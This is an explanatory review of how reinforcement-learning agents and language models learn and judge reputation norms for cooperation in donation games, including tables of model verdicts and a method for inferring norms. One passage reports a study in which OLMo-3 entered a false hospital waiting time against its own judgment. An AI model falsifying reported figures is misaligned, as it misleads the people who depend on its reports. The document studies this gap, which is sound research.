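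This is field evidence that people act on others' reputations. Members may also have wanted to improve their own records by providing the service, but they could do that with either kind of profile. Members who had apparently received more help were no more likely to agree, so there was no sign of paying it forward.

The reason a history of helping made the difference is less clear. Van Apeldoorn and Schram acknowledge that members may have trusted such people more. Bshary and Raihani suggest that people may instead reward helpful strangers to begin a relationship with a good partner. On a travel website, a member who hopes to visit Amsterdam has an obvious reason to help someone who provides the service there. If that person later returns the favour, the exchange is direct reciprocity.

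## Agents trained by reinforcement learning

The people in the experiments above already knew that generosity can earn a good reputation. Agents that learn only by reinforcement are not trained on human text, so any reputation norm they follow must come from their rewards or from something their designers built in.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to a higher total reward. It usually starts by acting at random, and nobody tells it which action was right.

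### Starting from nothing

A good reputation has no value until other agents treat those with good reputations better, and they have no reason to do so until reputations carry some information about behaviour. Agents that start with random policies face both problems at once. Each act of help reduces the helper's payoff by c and brings no clear return, so agents soon stop helping. Once every agent refuses to help, reputations can't help an agent find a better partner because no better partners exist.

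*Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) describes reputation-based cooperation as two coordination problems. Agents must agree on how to treat someone with a given label and on which behaviour earns that label.

They first removed the second problem by imposing stern judging on everyone. Ten agents played a two-way donation game, in which both players choose at the same time whether to help. The agents learned by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. With b/c = 5, they cooperated hardly more than under a norm that marks everyone bad regardless of what they do. Even with b/c = 10, cooperation reached only about 40%, whereas evolutionary models predict as much as 70% with b/c = 5.

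Replacing two of the ten learners with fixed agents that help only partners with good reputations solved this problem. Cooperation jumped once fixed agents made up 20% of the population, and the learners adopted the same rule. A simple calculation explains why two were enough. A learner's next partner is a fixed agent two times in nine, so with b = 5, a good reputation is worth 5 × 2/9, or about 1.1 points, in the next encounter, slightly more than the 1 point (c) it takes to earn. With only one fixed agent, it would be worth about 0.6 points.

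Anastassacos and colleagues also tried making part of each agent's reward the payoff it would get by playing against a copy of itself. An agent that always helps gets 5 − 1 = 4 points against its copy, while one that always refuses gets zero. Once this part makes up more than a fifth of the reward, always helping beats always refusing, whatever the other agents do. The change therefore encourages cooperation without relying on reputation.

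It raised cooperation to at most 75%, because the agents sometimes split into one camp that helped those labelled good and another that helped those labelled bad. Either convention sustains cooperation under stern judging if everyone follows it. If everyone helps the "bad" and refuses the "good", everyone ends up labelled bad and so receives help.

In the hardest version, the agents also had to learn how to judge. After each encounter, a randomly chosen agent labelled both players and received no reward for it. Without assistance, the agents learned to refuse to help anyone. Cooperation rose to only 30% when half the population were fixed agents, but to 80% when this was combined with the self-play reward. In 75% of cases the agents settled on image scoring and helped only those labelled good under that rule.

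Image scoring is the norm that best describes many people in the donation experiments, but here it had unusual support. It normally gives donors no reason to refuse anyone, but half of this population had no choice but to refuse anyone with a bad reputation.

### Imposing every norm in turn

*Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) compared norms for judging donors, all set by the designers. Agents belonged to a majority or a minority group and could see whether a recipient was in their own group. Each norm combined two rules, one for judging donors who met a member of their own group and one for judging donors who met an outsider. There were 16 possible rules for each case, which made 256 norms.

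Smit and Santos first calculated which norms could support high cooperation and similar payoffs for both groups. They then trained 50 Q-learners, 45 of them in the majority group, to test whether the agents would reach these outcomes. With b/c = 10, the agents came near the calculated levels under stern judging and close variants, but often failed to reach the cooperative outcome under other norms with equally good calculated results. At lower ratios, the results depended on how many agents initially preferred to help those with good reputations, even under stern judging.

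Stern judging did much better in Smit and Santos's experiment than at the same ratio in the experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues. One likely reason is that Smit and Santos programmed recipients to credit any help they received to their own last act as donor. This gives agents the link between helping and being helped, which they would otherwise have to discover. But the two experiments also differ in population size and in whether both players act at once, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

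### Paying agents for their reputations

Designers can also give reputation a value from the start by including it in the reward. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) placed 400 agents on a grid, where each played with its four neighbours. The agents learned whether to help and how to rate their neighbours from 0 to 1. An agent with game payoff r and reputation P learned from the reward βr + (1 − β)Pr, where β is the share of the payoff that doesn't depend on reputation.

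In a game where refusing to help earned 0.3 points more per neighbour than helping, cooperation reached 98% when agents' rewards depended on reputations. Cooperation was zero when agents could see reputations but their rewards did not depend on them. In a game where refusing earned only 0.1 points more, cooperation reached 95% when agents could see reputations, even though their rewards did not depend on them. Agents that saw their neighbours' past actions instead of reputations did not cooperate in either game.

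Refusers ended up with reputations below 0.1, and helpers with much higher ones. This is consistent with image scoring, but it could also fit simple standing or stern judging, because Ren and colleagues did not separate refusals of good neighbours from refusals of bad ones.

According to *The Reciprocity Gradient*, the published code for this experiment uses a different reward by default, adding four times an agent's reputation to its payoff. In the harsher game, an agent gains 1.2 points by refusing all four neighbours and 4 points by going from the worst reputation to the best, so it would have reason to help even if its neighbours ignored its reputation.

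The same concern applies to *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026), where agents learn how to behave under fixed assessment rules. Each agent's reputation, from −1 to 1, is added to its reward. Agents average their opinions with those of everyone within a set distance. Wu and Silva vary this distance from zero, which keeps opinions private, to one that covers the whole population.

In one game, 15 agents form new random groups of five each round, and each agent helps or refuses its whole group. Observers think better of any agent that helps, but think worse of one that refuses only if they were helping that agent themselves. Agents helped in about 95% of rounds no matter which range of gossip was tested, and refused when there was no reputation system.

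However, these agents did not need indirect reciprocity to cooperate. If everyone else helps, an agent that keeps helping earns 2 points per round and a reputation bonus approaching 1. One that keeps refusing earns 3 points but loses up to 1 for its bad reputation. Helping thus earns more, 3 points to 2, even if nobody acts on reputations. The bonus depends on the average opinion across the whole population, however far gossip travels, which may be why the reach of gossip made little difference. Wu and Silva suggest instead that the constant regrouping let agents observe most of the population for themselves.

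Wu and Silva's other game, Harvest, gives better evidence that agents acted on each other's reputations. Ten agents gather apples that regrow more slowly as they become scarce, and can temporarily remove one another with a beam. An agent's reputation worsens if it takes one of the last two apples in view or removes an agent with a good reputation. Removing an agent with a bad reputation carries no penalty, much like a justified refusal to help.

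Agents with reputations gathered more than 110 apples each, compared with about 50 for agents without them. When gossip travelled further, agents gathered more apples, left more for later and aimed the beam more consistently at those with bad reputations. But gossip that reached everyone also made earnings less equal. Wu and Silva suggest that the whole population then targeted any agent with a bad reputation, leaving it little chance to recover.

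In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), reputation changes how much weight agents give to different sources of information while they learn. This promotes cooperation without directly rewarding it.

### One learner among established judges

*The Reciprocity Gradient* uses only the donation game's payoffs as reward. It avoids the starting problem by putting a single learner among agents that already judge and help according to fixed rules. The learner must work out how much to give and what to report about those who give to it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. These reports make up the donors' reputations.

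Learning is difficult because the effects of a donation reach the learner through other agents' reports and later decisions, which standard learning methods treat as noise. In the new method, the learner watches the other agents and models how each one gives and reports. It then replays past games in these models and calculates how a small change in its own behaviour would change its total payoff.

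In one route through the chain, giving slightly more improves the recipient's report, the better report raises the learner's reputation, and the higher reputation brings more help from a later donor. The product of these three effects is the extra help received per unit given. If b times this product is greater than c, giving more benefits the learner. The method adds up the effects of all such routes, including those that pass through several agents, and does the same for the learner's reports.

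In the main test, the learner faced two opponents, with b = 10 and c = 1. One always refused to give, and the other gave more when its own reputation and the recipient's were high. Both opponents used simple standing in their reports. The learner earned 99% of the full-cooperation benchmark by giving only to agents with good reputations and praising only those who gave generously. Three standard methods earned 69% to 80% of that benchmark and learned to behave the same way towards everyone.

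The design rewarded the learner for reporting accurately. Praise made the conditional helper more generous, and a bad report about the refuser let the learner refuse to help it without harming its own reputation.

That test let the same pairs meet repeatedly, so some of the cooperation could be direct reciprocity. When each agent had only one chance to give to each of the others, the learner's earnings fell to 79% of the benchmark. It still chose whom to help by reputation, but its reports became the same for everyone. With three agents, this version lasts only six interactions, so a report has little time to affect anything. There is therefore stronger evidence that the method can learn an action rule than that it can learn useful gossip.

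### Learning the norm from payoffs alone

In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) came closest to starting from nothing. Their method, COOPER, trains all the agents together on game payoffs alone. Song, Huang and colleagues object to the reward used by Ren and colleagues because a better reputation gives more weight to the loss a helper takes when refused.

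Each of ten COOPER agents keeps a private score from −1 to 1 for every other agent, starting at zero. Before an encounter, it combines its scores with those of its neighbours in a social network. Afterwards, it updates its partner's score using their last two encounters. The agents learn how to combine and update scores, and nobody tells them that a high score is good. But they share their scores truthfully, because the designers gave them no way to lie.

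In a donation game with b = 0.5 and c = 0.3, cooperation reached 73% in a network where a few agents had many more links than the rest. It fell when Song and colleagues removed gossip and disappeared when they removed learning from direct encounters. It was also fragile in other ways:

| Change to the experiment | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| 30 agents instead of 10 | 40% |
| 60 agents instead of 10 | 34% |
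| Agents can manipulate their gossip | 47% |
| All scores start at 1 instead of 0 | 38% |

The larger populations had the same number of training steps as the smaller ones, so they might have improved with more training. COOPER also did only moderately well in a coin game, where two agents move around a grid collecting coins. An agent that takes a coin of the other's colour gains 1 point but makes the other lose 2.

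A COOPER agent can also replace the fixed helpers in the earlier experiment. Song and colleagues put one among agents that refused to help anyone whose score was 0.5 or lower. It kept helping them until they began to help it back, and gossip about their improved behaviour led them to help each other.

When every agent was linked to every other, all ten learned the same norm, which is not one of the leading eight. They alternated between helping and refusing, so they refused partners they had helped last time and helped those they had refused. Song and colleagues illustrate this with two players. A player's score falls by 1 when the partner helps them and rises by 1 when the partner refuses. Players help anyone who scores above −0.3 and refuse anyone below −0.6. Both scores start at zero, so both players help and both scores fall to −1. Both players then refuse, and both scores return to zero.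 Each player earns 0.2 points every other round, half of what they would earn by always helping.

In this example, a score records how a player has been treated, whereas a reputation normally records how the player has treated others. Song and colleagues call the policy a Nash equilibrium because a player who refuses once out of turn gains 0.3 points and loses 0.3 in the next round. But nothing players do affects their own scores, so a player who always refuses would get 0.5 points every other round, an average of 0.25 per round, compared with 0.1 for taking turns. The trained agents also use gossip and consider their own reputations, so they may be harder to exploit than the players in the example.

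Song and colleagues identified the norm from how agents treated partners after their own previous encounters with them, and each pair met about five times per episode. Such turn-taking is closer to direct than to indirect reciprocity. Cooperation dropped without gossip, which is better evidence that third-party information mattered.

### What the agents learned and what they were given

| Study | Learned | Supplied by the designers | Norm that emerged |
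|---|---|---|---|
| Anastassacos and colleagues, imposed norm | Whom to help | Stern judging; in some versions, fixed helpers or a self-play reward | None |
| Anastassacos and colleagues, learned norm | Whom to help and how to judge | Fixed agents as half the population; a self-play reward | Image scoring in 75% of cases |
| Smit and Santos | Whom to help | Each of 256 norms; a link between help received and the last act as donor | None |
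| Ren and colleagues | Whether to help and how to rate neighbours | A reward that depends on reputation; a penalty for disagreeing with other raters | High ratings for helpers, low for refusers |
| *The Reciprocity Gradient* | How much to give and what to report | The other agents' norms and behaviour | None, since only one agent learned |
| Song and colleagues | Whom to help, how to judge and how to use gossip | Truthful sharing; a memory of two encounters; the network | Turn-taking in the fully connected network |
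| Wu and Silva | How to behave | Assessment rules; averaging of opinions; a reputation bonus | None |

Stern judging worked well in some of these experiments, but only when designers imposed it. Of the populations that learned how to judge, none clearly arrived at stern judging or simple standing. This may be partly because a more accurate opinion of an agent mostly benefits whoever meets that agent next, so the judge's own reward gives it only a weak signal about which norm to use.

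## How language models judge those who help and those who refuse

Because language models are trained on human text, they can already answer questions about good and bad behaviour, so researchers don't have to wait for a norm to emerge from rewards. They can describe what a donor did and ask the model to judge it, much as they ask human raters.

Pires and colleagues asked 21 models to judge people who helped or refused to help someone else. They named a donor and a recipient in each prompt and told the model that it already considered the recipient good or bad. The donor then helped or refused, and the model had to give its new opinion of the donor in one word, "good" or "bad". There were four situations, since the recipient could be good or bad and the donor could help or refuse. Five wordings, nine contexts and 240 pairs of names made 10,800 versions of each situation, or 43,200 prompts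 in all. Some contexts left the kind of help vague. In one of the most specific, the recipient needed money to eat, and the researchers explained that helping would cost the donor money but benefit the recipient more.

The share of "good" verdicts in each situation gives four numbers for every model. Image scoring, simple standing, stern judging and shunning all prescribe the same verdicts when the recipient is good, so the other two numbers are enough to tell them apart. These are the shares of "good" verdicts for helping a bad recipient and for refusing one. Pires and colleagues plot each model as a point in a square with these two shares as its axes and one of the four norms at each corner.

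Pires and colleagues ran every model at temperature zero, a setting that removes most of the randomness from its answers. A point in the middle of the square therefore shows that the model's judgments changed with the names, context or wording, not that it was undecided. For example, a model that approved of refusing bad recipients 50% of the time approved in half of the versions.

### Agreement about good recipients, disagreement about bad ones

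The table shows how often 12 of the models called the donor good. (A number followed by B is a model's size in billions of parameters.)

| Model | Helps good recipient | Refuses good recipient | Helps bad recipient | Refuses bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 0% | 96% | 14% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 3% | 100% | 31% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 15% | 100% | 62% |
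| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 100% | 69% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 3% | 84% | 68% |
| Grok 2 | 100% | 0% | 72% | 51% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 3% | 62% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 0% | 61% | 1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96% | 0% | 46% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 2% | 27% | 83% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 85% | 100% | 84% |

Nineteen of the 21 models nearly always approved of donors who helped a good recipient, and 20 approved of donors who refused to help one no more than a quarter of the time. The exception was Llama 2 7B, which called almost everybody good.

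Fifteen models, including Llama 2 7B, also approved of helping a bad recipient at least 95% of the time. The other 14 differed mainly in how often they approved of a justified refusal, from 3% to 73% of the time, so they lie along the edge of the square between image scoring and simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B was near stern judging. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B fell between image scoring and shunning, while Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed no clear rule when the recipient was bad.

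In most families of models, later or larger versions were closer to simple standing. Approval of refusing a bad recipient rose from 31% in GPT-3.5 Turbo to 69% in GPT-4o. Part of this increase reflects greater approval of refusals in general, because approval of refusing a good recipient also rose, from 3% to 20%. But the gap between the two widened from 28 to 49 percentage points, so GPT-4o's judgments depended more on whether the recipient was good or bad.

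Models from the same company could still differ greatly, as did the three Llama models in the table, which are not from the same release. Pires and colleagues conclude that similar training methods and goals don't guarantee similar norms.

The models' judgments broadly resemble people's. In Yamamoto and colleagues' 2020 rating experiments, people approved of helping bad recipients almost as much as helping good ones, and rated justified refusals as neutral. But the models had to choose between "good" and "bad". Without a third option, people who withhold judgment on a refusal and people who are sure it was wrong might both answer "bad".

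The missing option matters even more if the right response is to leave the donor's reputation unchanged, as people did for justified refusals in the 2025 study by Yamamoto and colleagues. Pires and colleagues gave the models no previous opinion of the donor, so the models had no reputation to leave unchanged. Some of the disagreement between models may come from different ways of handling the missing reputation.

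Claude 3.7 Sonnet often replied that it had too little information to judge someone, especially when the donor had refused to help or the prompt didn't state the costs and benefits. Phi-4 did much the same. Pires and colleagues excluded these answers, so the figures for both cover only the cases the models judged.

### Names, contexts and added instructions

The names in the prompts came from four regions, and half were typically male and half typically female. On average, the models were more likely to approve when a woman refused to help a man than when a man refused to help a woman. Regional differences were largest when the donor and recipient seemed to come from different regions. Changing the gender or region of the names changed the average verdict by almost 10% at most.

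Context had a larger effect. The models were almost 40% less likely to approve of refusing a bad recipient when the prompt named a concrete need and spelled out the costs and benefits than when it did neither. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Small judged consistently across all these variations, but Grok 2 and Llama 3.3 70B changed their judgments. The one model close to stern judging therefore applied that norm less consistently than others applied image scoring.

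Pires and colleagues also tried to steer four models by adding a sentence to every prompt. The next table shows how often each model approved of helping a bad recipient, followed by how often it approved of refusing one.

| Added instruction | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Phi-4 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62%, 70% | 100%, 53% | 61%, 1% | 100%, 21% |
| Consider what you would have done as the donor | 61%, 68% | 100%, 84% | 31%, 0% | 100%, 14% |
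| Consider what would happen if everyone judged this way | 47%, 43% | 100%, 47% | 1%, 0% | 100%, 15% |
| Consider whether your opinion rewards cooperation and discourages its absence | 64%, 30% | 100%, 37% | 32%, 0% | 100%, 15% |
| Consider that your opinion affects others, and that the goal is to maximise cooperation | 87%, 44% | 100%, 48% | 83%, 0% | 100%, 15% |

Asking a model to imagine itself as the donor made Phi-4 judge justified refusals much more favourably, but made Llama 3.1 8B judge everyone more harshly. Asking what would happen if everyone judged the same way cut Llama 3.1 8B's approval of helping a good recipient from 85% to 2%, a norm that would leave a society with almost no good reputations.

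The instruction to maximise cooperation had the most consistent effect. It moved all four models towards image scoring, the intuitive rule of praising all help and condemning all refusals. In simulations by Pires and colleagues, however, stern judging was the best way to increase cooperation when reputations were public. None of the four instructions moved any model towards stern judging.

### Populations that adopt a model's verdicts

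In these simulations, the players stand for people who consult a language model about every donor and accept its verdict. Pires and colleagues report a "cooperation index", the long-run share of interactions in which the donor helps. When reputations were public, the index ranged from 0.24 at the shunning corner of the square to 0.96 at the stern judging corner, as in the earlier comparison of the four norms. Most of the models lie between image scoring (0.51) and simple standing (0.75).

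Those figures assume that a model always approves of helping good recipients and always disapproves of refusing them. Small departures from this can reduce cooperation. GPT-4o is fairly close to simple standing but produced little cooperation, which Pires and colleagues attribute to its occasional approval of people who refuse good recipients. Llama 2 7B produced none. Suppose everyone else has a good reputation and helps only those with good reputations. Under Llama 2 7B's norm, someone who always refuses looks good 85% of the time. With b = 5 and c = 1, the refuser earns 5 × 0.85, or about 4.2 points, while a helper earns 5 − 1 = 4.

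The ranking reversed when players formed their own opinions. Llama 3.3 70B's norm went from producing the most cooperation to producing almost none, because under stern judging one disagreement leads to others. Only norms close to image scoring, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's, kept cooperation at a moderate level whether reputations were public or private. The shift towards simple standing in newer models is therefore an improvement only if something keeps players' opinions in agreement.

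The simulation probably exaggerates disagreement among people who use the same model. When a norm approves of an act half the time, each simulated observer decides independently whether to approve. But the models' judgments varied with the names, contexts and wordings in the prompts, and observers of the same act would share at least the names and the context. People who use different models might disagree more than people who share one. GPT-4o approved of 69% of justified refusals and Claude 3.5 Haiku of 14%, but Pires and colleagues did not simulate a population that used both.

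They also acknowledge that it is unclear whether people would defer to a language model on this kind of question. The assumption may be more realistic for AI agents, which could use the same model to judge others and to act.

### Judging in groups of three

All 21 models date from February 2025 or earlier. Between September and December 2025, Wei and colleagues tested two later models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. The tests used their three-player game, in which each player either contributes one unit to a common pool or keeps it.

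The rule they derived for stable cooperation in this game is "all good, help; one bad, halt". A single bad player should be enough to stop contributions, as an example with three players shows. Suppose each can contribute one unit, and the pool multiplies contributions by 1.5 and splits the result equally. If all three contribute, each gains half a unit. If one refuses and the other two contribute, the pool returns one unit to each player, so the refuser gains one unit and the contributors gain nothing. When refusers are rare, a refuser almost always meets two good players, each of whom sees one good partner and one bad one. Good players must therefore withhold in that situation.

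For the same reason, it hardly matters how observers judge behaviour in groups with two bad partners. A norm for this game has 12 entries, one for each combination of the player's own reputation, the number of good partners and the action. Four entries require everyone to contribute when both partners are good, and a fifth lets a good player withhold when exactly one is bad. The other seven can take either value, which gives the 128 successful norms. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in groups of four, where 2,048 norms succeed.

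They asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether an action was acceptable in each of the 12 situations, 50 times per situation. To avoid the associations of "cooperate" and "defect", they called the actions X and Y. (The descriptions were less neutral than the labels, since X meant to "voluntarily shoulder a personal burden" for a shared outcome.) There were three versions of the prompt:

- The basic prompt explained the game and told the model to consider both reputations and payoffs.
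- The second added the main features of the leading eight, including that a good player may withhold help from a bad one.
- The third gave the model the goal of sustaining cooperation and deterring free riders, and mentioned that withholding can be an acceptable sanction.

With the basic prompt, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding in almost every situation, a pattern close to image scoring. With either kind of background information, they approved less often of contributing alongside bad players and more often of withholding. The change was largest when both partners were bad. When just one was bad, the models approved of a good player withholding in only a minority of runs, so they seldom followed the "one bad, halt" part of the rule. Using the words "cooperate" and "defect" gave similar results.

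Wei and colleagues treat this as a failure to grasp the full logic of stable cooperation. However, the background information about two-player games supports conflicting choices in a mixed group. Withholding help punishes the bad partner but also deprives the good one, whom a player should help under the leading eight. A model could apply the two-player principles sensibly and still reject "one bad, halt", which follows from a calculation about rare invaders that the prompts didn't include.

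### Comparing the two studies

GPT-5 judged justified refusals much as the older and smaller models had, although the trend among earlier models suggested it would approve of many of them. Wei and colleagues changed the task as well as the models, so this result doesn't show that the trend reversed. They asked whether an act was acceptable rather than whether a person was good, and their prompt spelled out the burden and the shared benefit. Pires and colleagues had found that stating costs and benefits alongside a concrete need made models harsher on refusals. Giving GPT-5 the original prompts would help separate the effect of newer models from that of the new task.

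The studies also measured consistency differently. Repeating a question 50 times shows how steady the answer is, but not whether another wording would change it. Pires and colleagues varied the wording thousands of times and found that some models that looked moderate on average made judgments that depended heavily on context.

The results suggest that models are more likely to follow hints about punishment than to work out which norm sustains cooperation. When Pires and colleagues gave their four models the goal of cooperation without mentioning sanctions, the models became less tolerant of justified refusals. Wei and colleagues' two models became more tolerant when given a similar goal and told that sanctions can be acceptable.

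### Leniency towards those who help the bad

Wei and colleagues call the models "overly forgiving", a description that covers two different judgments. The models approve of people who help the bad, which neither the leading eight nor the 128 group norms rule out. They also disapprove of good people who refuse to help the bad, which both sets of norms rule out. The models therefore depart most clearly from the theory by judging justified refusals too harshly, which leaves agents with little reason to refuse free riders.

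Even when reputations are public, approving of agents who help those with bad reputations lowers cooperation. In the simulations by Pires and colleagues, this approval accounts for the difference between cooperation levels of 0.75 and 0.96.

When opinions are private, the same leniency helps keep disagreements from spreading. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, analysed all eight norms when every observer judges independently and sometimes makes mistakes. The four norms that approve of a good donor helping a bad recipient, including simple standing, achieved almost full cooperation when mistakes were rare. Two of the stricter norms reached about 80%, and the other two, including stern judging, did much worse.

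But the four lenient norms are stable only if b is less than twice c. The reason is clearest under simple standing. Suppose observers misjudge a small share e of acts. Players who follow the norm refuse to help about 2e of the time, roughly half because they have misjudged the recipient and half because the recipient really has a bad reputation. Compared with someone who helps everyone, they save 2e × c, but their mistaken refusals look unjustified to others and lose them help worth e × b. If b is more than 2c, helping everyone earns more, and unconditional helpers can spread. Pires and colleagues used a b/c of 5 for their main comparison, well above this limit.

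Under a few of the 128 group norms, a population also needs some leniency to avoid getting stuck with bad reputations. In the example Wei and colleagues examined most closely, occasional undeserved good reputations let the population recover. It got stuck only when observers wrongly gave bad reputations more than about 20 times as often as they wrongly gave good ones.

Whether a lenient judge is a problem therefore depends on how productive helping is and on whether a platform publishes one verdict for everyone or each agent keeps its own opinion.

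### From verdicts to conduct

A model's verdict on a story reveals its assessment norm for that story. Researchers have to infer its action rule from whom it helps, because the model may not behave in the way it approves of.

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared what models say a character should do with what they do as that character, using 248 scenarios in which some pressure makes it tempting to do wrong. A model chose from the same list of actions in both roles. In one scenario, a hospital worker could save jobs by reporting an average waiting time of 29 minutes instead of the true 38. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that the worker should report the true figure, but as the worker it entered the false one in 20 of 32 attempts.

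Across the scenarios that passed screening, OLMo-3 took the action it had judged wrong about one time in five, more often than when Reblitz-Richardson removed the pressure. Llama 3.1 8B also acted against its own judgment, while Qwen 2.5 7B showed no detectable gap. Pires and colleagues tested both models, and Qwen's verdicts may be a better guide to its conduct than Llama's. The gap seems to depend on training after the initial stage, since another developer's model built on the same Llama 3.1 weights showed no gap either. However, the scenarios did not involve reputations, and a model might be more or less consistent in a donation game.

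*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) provides less direct evidence. Ten models answered a questionnaire about their values and then chose between actions in everyday dilemmas. The correlation between their stated values and the values behind their choices averaged only 0.32. It was 0.41 for 47 people who did the same, so people's stated values are not a much better guide to their choices.

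Models can also be stricter or milder when they act than when they judge. In *Outraged AI* (2025), GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 punished unfair divisions of money more often than people did, and were less deterred by the cost. They punished much more when the split was 16:14 than when it was 15:15. But in the experiment by Pires and colleagues, models with the same names approved of helping bad recipients 84% to 100% of the time.

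Llama 3.3 70B showed the opposite contrast. It was the strictest judge of people who help the bad, but it punished less than people did in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), which used a game where players could reward or punish one another. Llama and the other conventional models, which don't reason at length before answering, punished at most once for every two rewards, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded. Both games let players take something away from others, while a donor can only withhold help, so neither result shows how these models would treat a recipient with a bad reputation.

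## Inferring an agent's norm from whom it helps

In a donation game, an agent chooses whether to help each recipient but doesn't state its opinion of them. Researchers can infer its assessment norm from these choices if it meets recipients who would count as good under one norm and bad under another.

In the earlier example, Ana refused to help Ben, who had a good reputation. Dan then helped Ana, while Cara refused to. Suppose an agent knows all this and can help Cara, Dan, both or neither. If it helps everyone it considers good and no one else, as donors do in *Threshold behavior of a social norm in response to error proneness* (2025), each norm leads to a different pair of choices. An image scorer refuses Cara and helps Dan. A follower of simple standing helps both, a follower of stern judging helps only Cara, and a follower of shunning helps neither.

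Testing an agent with only Cara and Dan is not enough, because some agents ignore reputations. One that helps everybody looks like a follower of simple standing, and one that refuses everybody looks like a follower of shunning. Ana and Eva (who helped Ben) are therefore added as control recipients. All four norms mark Ana bad and Eva good, so an agent that follows any of them would refuse Ana and help Eva. In the table, 1 means that the agent should help.

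| Agent's rule | Cara (refused a bad person) | Dan (helped a bad person) | Ana (refused a good person) | Eva (helped a good person) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Simple standing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stern judging | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shunning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always help | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Weighing the choices

Suppose an agent departs from its own rule 10% of the time, and it helps 16 of 20 recipients like Cara and 18 of 20 like Dan.

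Simple standing predicts help every time, so it gets 34 of the 40 choices right. Image scoring gets 22 right, the four refusals of Cara and the 18 acts of help for Dan. A correctly predicted choice has a probability of 0.9 and a wrongly predicted one 0.1, so the likelihood ratio between the two norms is

(0.9³⁴ × 0.1⁶) / (0.9²² × 0.1¹⁸) = 9¹².

The agent's choices are therefore about 280 billion times as likely under simple standing as under image scoring. Only Cara's trials distinguish these two norms, because both prescribe helping Dan. Dan's 20 trials help rule out stern judging, which correctly predicts 18 choices, and shunning, which correctly predicts six.

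But "always help" also correctly predicts 34 of the first 40 choices. Suppose the agent then helps three of 20 Anas and 19 of 20 Evas. Simple standing correctly predicts 70 of the 80 choices, image scoring 58 and "always help" 56. The choices are 9¹⁴, or about 23 trillion, times as likely under simple standing as under "always help". If the agent had helped 17 of the Anas, the same ratio would have favoured "always help".

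Every norm prescribes the same choice in the controls, so they can also be used to check the assumed error rate. The agent made four mistakes in 40 control choices, which matches the assumed 10%.

### Mixtures and repeated answers

These large ratios compare only the rules on the list. Suppose a share m of the population follows simple standing and the rest follow image scoring, all with a 10% error rate. The chance that a randomly chosen member helps Cara is then 0.9m + 0.1(1 − m). When m is 7/8, this chance is 0.8, which matches the observed 16 helps in 20 trials. That result is only about 2.4 times as likely under this mixture as under pure simple standing, which is too little to choose between them. Twenty trials can therefore rule out a population made up entirely of image scorers, but they don't show that everyone follows standing.

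If the population helps 10 of the 20 Caras, image scoring and simple standing fit equally well. Half the agents might follow one norm and half the other, or every agent might switch between them depending on the wording. The agents, like many of the human raters, might also have no firm view of justified refusals. We can distinguish these cases by looking at each agent's choices under each wording. An agent with a firm norm helps nearly all the Caras or nearly none, whatever the wording, while one with no firm view helps about half under any wording.

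The calculation also treats each choice as independent, which is often wrong for language models. A researcher might get 20 trials by using five wordings four times each. If the model always answers a given wording the same way, those 20 trials contain only five independent choices about Cara. If it helps her under four of the five wordings, the ratio is 9³, or 729, in favour of simple standing over image scoring.

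### An early test of GPT-4

In *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, Leng and Yuan (2023) tested GPT-4 for both upstream and downstream reciprocity. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but they show which questions a simpler design leaves unanswered.

For downstream reciprocity, Leng and Yuan adapted the Swiss students' experiment, with ten GPT-4 agents and six rounds. Recipients with an image score of zero received help half the time, and those with higher scores received it more often. This shows at most that GPT-4 favoured recipients who usually gave. They analysed the agents' choices by image score, which is the same for Cara and Ana, so the result cannot distinguish image scoring from simple standing.

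Even the link with image scores may be weaker than it looks. Receiving help was always worth 4 francs, but the cost of giving varied between conditions. Agents gave more than 90% of the time when it cost 1 or 2 francs, about half the time when it cost 3, and rarely when it cost 4. A lower cost raises both agents' scores and their chances of receiving help. Pooling the conditions would therefore produce a correlation between scores and donations even if donors ignored scores. Comparing recipients within a single condition avoids this problem.

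To test upstream reciprocity, Leng and Yuan had GPT-4 play someone who had received a gift and could pass points either to the giver or to a third person. It gave away about half of what it had received in both cases. They count this as paying it forward, but an agent that splits any sum evenly would do the same. They also found that fairness was one of the main reasons in the model's explanations. A control in which the points were not a gift from anyone would show whether the gift mattered.

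### Who counts as a bad person?

Cara is a useful test only if the agent thinks Ana is bad, and that judgment can depend on the norm the researcher is trying to identify.

Suppose a researcher wants another recipient like Cara and chooses Gita. Gita refused to help Hugo, who had earlier refused to help Iris. Iris is bad under all four norms because she had refused a newcomer with a good reputation. Hugo is bad under image scoring and shunning because he refused someone, but good under simple standing and stern judging because the person he refused was bad. Gita is therefore bad under all four norms, under the first two because she refused someone and under the other two because the person she refused was good.

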